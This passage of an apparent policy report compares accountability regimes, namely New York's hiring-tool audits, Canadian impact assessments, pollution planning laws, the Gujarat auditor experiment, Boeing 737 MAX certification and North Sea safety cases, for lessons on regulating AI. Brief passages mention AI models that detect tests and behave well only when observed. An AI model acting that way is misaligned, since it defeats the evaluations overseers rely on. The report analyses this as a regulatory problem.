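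The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, including the ratios, and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Unlike the performance standards described in the first section, Local Law 144 requires a measurement but sets no minimum ratio. An employer may publish a result of 0.5 and keep using the tool under this law, though applicants could still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

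Employers also decide whether the law applies. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection interpreted this narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that it needs no audit because its recruiters give the tool's score no more weight than the interview, and it doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

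### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents, searching as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

These low counts do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may be withholding one, may have ignored the law, may use no such software, or may have decided that its software is exempt. The share of employers using covered tools that published an audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used such tools, to 100%, if only the 18 that published audits did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing posted cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

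The published audits may also give too favorable a picture. Nearly all reported ratios above 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below that level may indicate discrimination between groups. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues also learned from auditors that some employers had paid for an audit and then, on their lawyers' advice, not published it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it as evidence. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a full year could in theory cost about $550,000, but that deters only employers that expect the city to notice.

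In its December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the Office of the New York State Comptroller found little reason to expect this. The city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

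Better-trained inspectors would probably have found more of the 17. However, an employer that considers its tool exempt could dispute any of them. The department would then need to learn how the employer's recruiters weigh a score to settle the matter.

### Why firms reshape these duties

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst anticipated much of this in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He writes that a legal duty to assess is meant to make a firm consider social harm while the design can still change, and to leave a record that the public and policymakers can learn from.

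Both purposes depend on information that only the firm has, so a regulator has to leave the firm some discretion and hope for its cooperation. Selbst expects the firm's ordinary habits to shape how it uses that discretion, which can undermine either purpose even if nobody breaks the law. Lawyers who want to avoid liability will discourage engineers from writing down problems, and managers who want to sell a product will treat the assessment as one more form to complete before launch.

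He is more optimistic about the record than about early reflection, because regulators can learn something from many imperfect assessments, while a design changes only if someone reconsiders it. He also hopes that regular practice will gradually change professional culture, particularly if the law requires information at "pause points", when engineers already stop to document their work.

New York's experience is difficult to reconcile with this optimism, because eighteen audits, probably not a representative sample, show very little about hiring software in general. ArriveCAN supports Selbst better, even though its assessment did not prevent the harm. The health agency had written down why it considered mistakes reversible, so the privacy commissioner could quote that reasoning and identify the design choices that undermined it. Canadian departments have less to fear from publication than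 a private employer does, since they are not selling anything, but their early record of late publication suggests that commercial pressure is only part of the problem.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic difficulty in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. Drawing on the history of impact assessments in other fields, they argue that people with authority decide which harms count as "impacts", how to measure them and who must respond. If an organization decides this alone, it will tend to choose measures that suit its existing procedures, and these may have little to do with what people suffer. The researchers therefore want affected communities and several kinds of experts to help define impacts.

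In New York, a tool that rejects good applicants at random has a perfect impact ratio because it rejects every group at the same rate. The ratio also would not show that a tool rejects most people over 50. In Canada, officials judged that the effects of a mistake by ArriveCAN would be brief and reversible, but vaccinated travelers wrongly ordered to quarantine could wait almost a month for an official correction.

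This objection has limits, because any assessment has to leave things out and a broad duty to consider all harms would be hard to enforce. A regulator can check an impact ratio more easily than a vague promise of fairness. Still, whoever writes the questions largely determines what an honest assessor can find, and Canada's secretariat has changed its questions repeatedly. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes revisions to the criteria and the scoring. The questionnaire had 85 questions at the time of the fourth review and now has 106, including more detailed ones about systems and their effects.

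### What perfect enforcement would leave unsolved

To separate a weak tool from weak enforcement, imagine that every organization obeyed the rules in full.

In Canada, departments would then publish every assessment before launch and revise it after each significant change. That would end the delays that Bitar and colleagues described. But departments would still score their own projects, give unknown risks the lowest value, and sometimes miss a way of causing harm that no question covers. Expert reviewers could catch some of these errors, but they do not review systems wrongly rated Level I.

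In New York, perfect enforcement would mean that every tool the law covers is audited and that the city answers complaints about missing audits. It would not extend the law to employers whose recruiters give a score slightly less weight, or require anyone to abandon a biased tool. More inspectors cannot close these gaps, because the first is in the law's scope and the second is in the consequences attached to an audit. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, also reports a practical obstacle in that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. A stronger law could help with this by requiring the companies to hand the data over.

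The evidence against audits and assessments in general is therefore weaker than it looks. New York hardly tried a compulsory audit in the ordinary sense, since employers could in effect excuse themselves. But there is strong evidence against letting an organization decide in private whether the law applies to it, which also matters for the newer state laws on frontier developers.

### Harm that appears only after launch

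A vendor might update its hiring software two months after an audit, and the new version might start to reject more women. The next annual audit would probably reveal this, up to ten months later, if the employer had enough applicants for a reliable calculation. If several employers shared one audit based on their combined data, a problem at one company might not show up in the average. The audit would not cover problems other than unfair selection, such as leaks of applicants' records.

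Canada's directive is better designed to catch unexpected problems, because departments must monitor outcomes and review their assessments on a schedule. But the ArriveCAN defect affected only 0.5% of submissions in the period, and the privacy commissioner accepted that passive monitoring would probably not have detected it. The agency found the defect through complaints, more than two weeks after the release. Travelers could complain because they knew they were vaccinated, so the notice had to be wrong. A rejected job applicant usually cannot tell whether the software made a mistake, which may be one reason the city received only two complaints.

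Neither regime would reveal much about a system that behaves well when observed and badly otherwise, because both rely on records of observed behavior. Canada's directive also exempts systems in test environments. That exemption is sensible for a benefits calculator, which can't hurt anyone until officials use it, but it would also exempt a system that can do damage during testing.

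## Pollution planning laws and auditors' pay: what was measured

Canada and New York City made accountability tools compulsory, but neither case shows whether this reduced harm to people. Pollution control offers better evidence. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made factories plan how to reduce the risks of toxic chemicals. Researchers later ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat on who should choose and pay a factory's auditor.

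### Where planning duties fit, and why they are hard to check

Coglianese and Lazer recommend planning duties where results are hard to measure and firms differ widely, since each firm knows its own processes best. Such a duty can help even when a firm has no wish to pollute. A manager may never look for a way to use fewer chemicals, because the search costs more than it seems likely to save. If the law requires the search, the firm may find changes that save money. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act relies on this effect. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace them through the plant and write a plan for using less, which a state-authorized planner certifies. The firm doesn't have to carry out the plan, and the public can't read it.

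A regulator that can't measure results will also struggle to tell whether a plan worked. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that the conditions that rule out other kinds of regulation may also make it harder to judge what good management is. They also describe an incentive problem, because a firm's inside knowledge is most useful for hazards that an inspector would never find, and those are the hazards it can most safely leave out of its plan.

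In the early years of the American food safety rules, the Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether staff followed the plant's safety plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices estimated that they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses.

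### Falling numbers without a comparison

Coglianese and Lazer collected the results available in 2003, which mostly looked good.

| Planning rule | Reported change | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Meat and poultry safety | *Salmonella* became about 10–60% less common, depending on the product | The department also set limits for *Salmonella* |
| Chemical accident prevention | Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% from 1987 to 1997 | The two federal rules date only from 1992 and 1996 |
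| Toxic chemicals in Massachusetts | Use fell by 41% from 1990 to 1999, and emissions by 87% | Many other New England states also beat the national average without such a law |

The meat figures are puzzling because bacteria became rarer even though nearly all the plants the department examined closely had defective plans. Perhaps even an incomplete plan helps. The *Salmonella* limits may also have caused much of the decline, in which case the improvement is partly a success for performance standards. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that their figures do not control for other causes.

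### Factories in 14 states

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used several years of data on just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants to compare changes in pollution in the 14 states with planning laws for toxic chemicals with changes elsewhere. This comparison avoids crediting a law with the whole decline in its state. In a hypothetical case where releases fell by 40% in states with a law and by 30% in the others, only the difference of 10 percentage points could be an effect of the law.

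Bennear found that plants subject to the laws reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practice source reduction, which means creating less pollution instead of capturing it afterwards. This second result makes the laws' effect on releases more convincing, because a review of the production process should lead to source reduction. It also suggests that at least some managers used the planning to run their factories differently.

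However, the states chose whether to adopt a law, so the study is not an experiment. A state where voters care strongly about pollution may pass a law and also put pressure on factories in other ways. Comparing changes over time removes constant differences between states, but not differences in trends that began before the laws.

The figures for toxic releases also come from the plants' own reports to a federal register. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution prevention plans, notes that a regulator's ability to monitor pollution could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulator can verify the reports. A plant that starts measuring carefully may report more pollution without releasing more.

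In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese accepts that planning rules can lead firms to reduce risks but calls the evidence on their long-term efficacy "less clear". He worries that firms will take the duty to plan seriously at first and later treat it as routine paperwork. This matters for AI developers because their plans would have to stay useful through many generations of models.

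### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied false reporting directly in an experiment in Gujarat, where industrial plants had to have their emissions audited and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Their paper, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher.

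Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did. Even if every plant the auditors reported was a real offender, they missed 52 of every 59 offenders, or 88%.

The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organization that supports evaluations of development programs. Of these plants, 240 went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent agencies checked the auditors' work. These auditors could therefore no longer win repeat business by pleasing a plant, and they risked being caught if they made up numbers.

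Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants falsely appeared to comply with the standards. The plants then reduced their emissions. The reform changed the auditors' incentives but not the pollution limits, so the plants had probably been relying on false reports to protect them from the regulator. Because the reform combined several changes, the effect of each is hard to separate. For example, random assignment might achieve little without the checks if auditors could still take bribes.

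This case gives the most encouraging answer so far to the three questions asked of every case. Managers could have chosen to pollute less, and they could have known their emissions by measuring them. Better audits then led them to change their decisions, something the staff auditors in the 2020 framework had no reliable way to achieve. New York's hiring law, by contrast, lets an employer or vendor choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system.

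The reform also needed a cooperative regulator, since an agency that did not want to know how bad its audits were could have refused to take part. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how the Gujarat Pollution Control Board took part from the start, approving the changes under study and placing people on the research team. The board later began to revise its audit rules in response to the findings.

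Gujarat's auditors, however, were checking emissions against a numerical limit, not assessing plans. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an auditor's independence matters when there is something definite to measure, but much weaker evidence about whether an independent auditor could recognize a good plan.

### The case for leashes

Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear's study, and another that found less foodborne illness after a planning rule for juice makers, when they argue for regulating AI with "leashes" instead of "guardrails". A guardrail is a fixed barrier that protects drivers without supervision, but its builder must know where the road goes. Coglianese and Crum think regulators can't know where AI is going, because people keep finding new uses for the models and developers keep changing them. A leash allows more movement but only works while someone holds it. In their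 proposal, the developer holds the leash by continually looking for risks and responding to them, and the regulator makes sure the developer keeps doing so.

Coglianese and Crum suggest deciding which AI systems need planning requirements by asking whether a human doing the same task would face regulation, and what the worst outcome could be. A company with a bad film recommender might lose customers, while a pizza delivery robot might cause a road accident. This test works well for products with one purpose, but the worst outcome of a general-purpose model may be unknown. They reply that planning is especially valuable when harms are hidden or hard to define, because it forces the developer to search for them, and that it may be the only practical option.

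That is partly an argument by elimination. It gives a good reason to prefer planning duties to a long list of technical instructions, but planning duties could be the best option available and still fail to prevent the harm. Coglianese and Crum would also keep some fixed rules for well-understood dangers. For instance, a regulation might require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when someone asks how to hurt themselves.

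Coglianese and Crum argue that regulators or other outsiders must audit the plans to keep them from becoming mere paperwork, and that the auditors need information about how the developer trained the system and how it operates. They also want a central, mandatory system for reporting AI incidents, partly modeled on the anonymous channel that American aviation authorities provide for reports about unsafe pilots.

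Coglianese and Crum (2025) add in a companion chapter, *Regulating Multifunctionality*, that the regulator will need enough money, top talent and good leadership, more so than in other fields. They would allow it to order emergency audits when it learns of a dangerous defect. They also expect developers to make less effort if the regulator becomes less attentive.

Expertise belongs on this list because meat inspectors without it could not judge the plans. An AI regulator would need staff who can tell whether a plan to control an advanced model is sound, and it would probably have to compete with developers to hire them.

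A regulator of frontier AI developers would have one clear advantage over food and chemical regulators because few companies train frontier models. The American rule on chemical processes covers more than 25,000 sites. Coglianese and Lazer note that approving every plan in advance becomes too expensive when an agency has many sites and little money. This is apparently why American fish inspectors check plans afterwards, while their better-funded Canadian counterparts approve them first. With only a handful of developers to oversee, an AI regulator could read every plan before training starts, though it might not be able to judge them.

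### Looking for an equivalent of the pollution reading

Researchers can measure pollution separately from planning. An instrument in a chimney gives the same reading whether or not the managers wrote a good plan, so researchers in Gujarat could prove the auditors wrong. It is unclear what could provide a similar check for AI.

An outside team can repeat a model evaluation, such as a test of whether a model finds flaws in software, and compare its result with the developer's, but only if someone has thought of the test. Coglianese and Crum also warn that firms required to publish test results may falsify them, or find ways to score well without doing much about the underlying problem.

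A factory owner can cheat too, by running the plant more cleanly on the day of the audit, but an unannounced visit would catch that. Unannounced tests are less useful for a model that can detect a test from its contents and behave differently. The developer may be as unaware of this as the inspector, so an honest report can still be wrong.

Counting accidents avoids this problem because it measures actual harm rather than test performance. But as Coglianese and Lazer observe of chemical plants, serious accidents are rare, and no laboratory test exists for safe handling. A few years without one may therefore reflect good luck. The count also depends on people noticing accidents and reporting them. If reported AI incidents doubled after a new law, systems might have become more dangerous, or companies might have become more candid.

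Bennear's comparison would also be hard to repeat for AI developers. She studied thousands of plants, many of them in states without a planning law. There are only a few frontier developers, and each changes its models and safety practices every few months, so a researcher would have no similar group to compare with the regulated one.

The evidence for planning duties is thus strongest where someone can measure the results, which is also where a regulator least needs to rely on planning. It is weakest for rare accidents with no agreed test, and the most serious risks from AI look more like these. Planning may still work for such risks, but a regulator might require it for years without finding out whether it does.

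The Gujarat reform is easier to transfer to AI than the planning laws. A regulator could assign evaluators to developers at random, pay them from a common fund, and have a second team repeat some of their tests. This should work for capabilities that a model shows reliably when asked, and it would make reporting a flattering score riskier. It would not help with a model that behaves well only during tests.

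## Boeing's 737 MAX: certification work delegated to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the work of certifying a new design, and it certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor had triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

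The most detailed account of how the aircraft was certified is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its language is often accusatory. But it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records, including Boeing's internal emails, and relies on the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigators for what happened on the flights that crashed.

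### Why the FAA relies on Boeing's engineers

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. A manufacturer's engineers know their aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything. The FAA is meant to hand over well-understood, low-risk items and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

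The employees who do this work are called authorized representatives. They act for the FAA, but Boeing pays and supervises them, so they share an interest with the people they check, as internal auditors do. Before 2005, the FAA appointed such engineers individually and stayed in regular contact with them. It now authorizes the company, and Boeing appoints and manages about 1,500 representatives. Boeing's managers also filter the representatives' questions to the FAA, which saves the agency time but means it hears less from them.

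Two reviews of the FAA office that oversees Boeing counted 42 and 45 staff, of whom 23 or 24 were engineers. Boeing had more than 60 representatives for each FAA engineer. The FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX (32%) to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. According to an international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, the agency at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated that too.

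Unlike the auditors at the fictional Company X, Boeing's representatives had legal authority, but this did not make them independent. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### How MCAS worked

To compete quickly with a new, more efficient Airbus, Boeing put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.

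MCAS was meant to correct the handling. When the angle of attack was high, it lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, the software lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. After the pilots corrected this, it could lower the nose again. It did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

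In March 2016 Boeing's program leaders approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

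Boeing counted on pilots to deal with a malfunction. They could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the stabilizer, and federal guidance assumes they will react within four seconds. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, the crew recovered because a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognized the problem and told them what to do. The captain did not record that they had used the switches, so the next day's crew did not know what had worked.

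### Warnings that stayed inside Boeing

Several people at Boeing had noticed parts of the problem years earlier.

| Date | What Boeing's staff found or asked | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic" | Repeated the finding in at least six internal documents |
| December 2015 | Was MCAS vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor? | Delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on one sensor |
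| June 2016 | After a test flight, could pilots cope if MCAS kept activating, or if it received faulty data? | Found no real violation of requirements and made minor adjustments |
| August 2017 | An alert that should tell pilots when the two sensors disagree did not work on most of the fleet | Planned to fix it in 2020 and kept delivering aircraft |

The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about any of these before the first crash. At least four authorized representatives knew about the 10-second result. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of sharing the documents containing that result with the FAA, and said no rule required it to. The alert, however, was part of the design the FAA had approved, so it had to work on every aircraft delivered.

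Some people within the company also lacked this information. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that when he approved the 2016 redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. A regulator that had questioned only him would have learned little about these problems.

In 2021 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the aircraft's most dangerous feature, until after the first accident. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a well-designed procedure will be enough.

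Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA looked. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and an authorized representative agreed. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but according to the record of the meeting, that name was for internal use only. The description was technically correct, because MCAS is part of the speed trim system. But the amount of scrutiny depended on a description supplied by the company that wanted less of it, much as the New York rule lets employers decide whether their hiring software needs an audit.

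### Conduct and technical behavior

The technical causes of the crashes are fairly simple. MCAS relied on one sensor, activated repeatedly, and could move the stabilizer far enough to overcome the pilots' efforts to control the plane. Only the sensor had to malfunction, because programmers had written the software to respond this way.

Boeing's engineers could have made MCAS compare both sensors or limited it to a single activation, and its managers could have accepted simulator training for pilots. Any of these changes would probably have made the crashes much less likely. Poor maintenance may also have contributed, and the House committee records allegations against both airlines. But sensors sometimes fail on any large fleet, so a safe design has to allow for it.

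Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid such changes. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from the program's regression testing of aircraft electronics, which checks that changes have not broken existing functions. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million. By comparison, Boeing paid $12 million in a 2015 settlement over earlier safety and quality violations, and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement.

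The danger was less obvious before 2018 than it can seem in hindsight. The 10-second result came from one pilot in one test, and Boeing's test pilots dismissed the concerns raised in 2016. Still, Boeing could have resolved the question with existing methods, by putting more crews in a simulator with a false sensor reading and timing their responses.

In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. If the fleet's lifetime were 30 years, that would average one crash every two years, which may be why officials thought they had time. The Ethiopian crash came three months after the estimate. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.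 The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

The FAA could have made Boeing decide differently, because it had the power to withhold the certificate and later to ground the aircraft. It lacked information before the first crash, but more information might not have led it to act. In a separate dispute over whether debris from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, FAA management approved the design even though at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, thought it did not comply with the rules.

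### The 2020 reform and four missing bolts

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Manufacturers must tell the agency about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and explain how it might fail. Before the FAA delegates the review of a safety assessment, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react. The agency also approves the employees a company selects to represent the FAA. These employees may speak to FAA staff directly, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can be fined.

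These provisions closely match what went wrong with MCAS, but they depend on honest testing. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was recertifying the MAX. The tests measured how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, something Boeing had misjudged in the original certification.

The reform also took time to carry out. In a February 2021 statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), its chair, Peter DeFazio, urged the FAA to implement the reform without delay. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that, in the inspector general's view, "much work remains". Three years later, an expert panel set up under the act found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against its representatives but had not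 eliminated them, particularly in decisions about pay.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had made the required record of its removal.

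This was a production error, while the 2020 law dealt mainly with the approval of designs. The accident is therefore weak evidence about whether the new disclosure duties work, but better evidence about what happens when a regulator takes back delegated work. Since 2019 the FAA, not Boeing, had issued the final airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, and this aircraft had received one even though its bolts were missing. Inspectors who rely on factory records can't detect work that nobody recorded. A later audit by the inspector general found broader weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

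In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates, in alternate weeks. The agency argued that its inspectors could then spend more time watching production. An inspector on the factory floor might have noticed the missing bolts, so this is a reasonable use of scarce staff if the inspectors do move there.

### Written software and trained models

Programmers wrote MCAS to meet a set of requirements. Anyone who knew those requirements, and knew that the software used one sensor, could work out on paper what a false reading would do. Nobody can do this for a trained AI model, whose developer usually has to try an unusual input to find out what happens. The MAX case is strong evidence that a regulator needs the information a company holds, but it gives no reason to think that an AI company will hold the equivalent information about its model.

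The pilots' reaction time is a closer parallel. Boeing could learn it only by testing, not from design documents, and the one alarming result never reached the regulator. An AI developer might see a model do something dangerous in a handful of trial runs and dismiss these as outliers. A duty to disclose such results would help, but the 2020 law would be hard to copy. It singles out systems that act without a pilot's command, which are few and easy to identify on an airliner. An AI agent chooses most of its steps without a specific command, so a similar rule would cover nearly everything it does.

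Boeing certified the MAX as a modified 737, so the review concentrated on the changes and the areas they affected. The international panel warned that this approach can miss how a seemingly small change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. Experts consulted by a government committee said that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer, while the House committee thought it might have exposed the danger. Boeing's engineers could at least list the parts that MCAS affected. An AI developer that retrains a model to improve one skill may also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks, and has no comparable list to show which earlier tests to repeat.

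## Safety cases after Piper Alpha, and the losses of Nimrod XV230 and Deepwater Horizon

A company that produces oil and gas in British waters must argue, in a document called a safety case, that its installation is acceptably safe, and may not operate the installation until a regulator accepts the argument. This duty is more open-ended than Boeing's, which was to show that the 737 MAX met the FAA's rules. OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training AI models.

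### The fire on Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum. The fires that followed destroyed the platform, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. According to the energy minister's summary of his report in Hansard (1990), the official record of the British parliament, Cullen blamed poor communication and weak management control. More of the men in the accommodation area might have survived if someone had told them to get out by any means they could.

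In 1987 a worker had already died after a failure in Occidental's permit-to-work system, the paperwork that shows each shift which equipment is out of service for repair. The company was prosecuted and fined, but opposition spokesman Frank Dobson said it did not change its arrangements.

Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, but they paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. Dobson said that at the time of the fire the energy department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. The minister replied that by 1990 the department had 60 inspectors, twice as many as in 1980.

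Cullen's main recommendation was that operators assess their own installations and present the results to the regulator as a safety case. It would cover the company's safety management system, its control of major hazards, and the crew's refuge and means of escape. The operator would also audit whether its staff followed the system, and the regulator would review those audits. Cullen wanted new regulations that mostly set goals, with detailed rules where necessary. He also wanted a single specialist regulator inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety agency.

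The government agreed and issued regulations in 1992. They resemble the American planning laws for toxic chemicals, except that a Massachusetts factory does not have to follow its own plan. From November 30, 1995, it was illegal to operate a British offshore installation without an accepted safety case.

### Claim, argument and evidence

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She adopts this narrow definition because people use the term in many ways. The argument connects a claim to the evidence for it.

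HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that HSE asked the owner of a drilling rig to justify its view that the crew could reach the rear lifeboats during a fire. The owner might claim that everyone can get from the refuge to those lifeboats. The argument might be that the crew needs six minutes and the route stays passable for fifteen. The evidence would be timed drills, plus tests or calculations of how quickly the route heats up.

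Each part can be wrong separately. If the owner timed the drills in daylight and calm weather, the six minutes may be too low. If the argument ignores smoke, even accurate figures for heat do not establish the claim. A reviewer has a good chance of noticing that omission because the owner had to write down why fifteen minutes is long enough. In the real case, the owner agreed to add heat protection along the routes.

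An owner must show that it has reduced the risk from major accidents as far as is reasonably practicable, which leaves room for argument about cost. HSE's assessors raise their doubts in written notes. By March 1995 they had sent 588 notes about serious doubts, including 13 about problems that owners had to resolve before HSE would accept the safety case.

In a limited sample, only about 10% of the notes led to tangible safety improvements. The rest produced clarifications or further information, which suggests that much of the process was paperwork. HSE replied that owners who expected a thorough review had probably made improvements before submitting their safety cases. HSE also had real power over owners. One owner, which had failed to show that the risks to its rig's crew were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig, withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in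 Britain.

### Did the North Sea become safer?

HSE found thirteen safety cases with usable risk estimates from before and after planned improvements. Across these installations, the expected number of deaths fell by about 70%, from about 4 a year to 1.19. On one platform that opened in 1978, the estimated annual risk of death fell from about 1 in 256 to 1 in 1,200. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the total reduction. The planned work made no difference to the highest individual risk, which was on a small platform that people visited only for maintenance.

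These figures are predictions by the operators' own staff and contractors, not counts of deaths, and the operators had not yet finished all the improvements. HSE was also evaluating its own regime, although it acknowledged that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause.

Other causes are easy to find. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*, operators were expected to spend £750 million on safety between the fire and the end of 1990, more than two years before the regulations took effect. A separate 1989 rule covered emergency valves on pipelines. The three old platforms were undergoing major refits, partly for commercial reasons. When researchers from Aberdeen University asked 21 companies what had changed their safety management, nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced it, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited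 Cullen's report. The two influences partly overlap, because companies had learned from the report what the regulations would probably require.

The researchers also collected 1,102 questionnaires from offshore workers. Of the respondents, 72% said the requirement made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But more than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases, so the workers' confidence is weak evidence of how well the system worked.

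Accident statistics do not settle the question either. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the British regime at HSE, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that major accidents are too rare for a good comparison, and that ordinary injuries are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. He has reason to defend the regime, but this point weakens his own side's case as much as anyone's.

A near miss in November 2003, a decade into the safety case regime, shows how much depends on luck. A gas line ruptured on BP's Forties Alpha platform and flooded it with methane, but the day was windy and nothing ignited the gas. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, BP admitted that it had broken the law by letting pipes corrode and paid a $290,000 fine.

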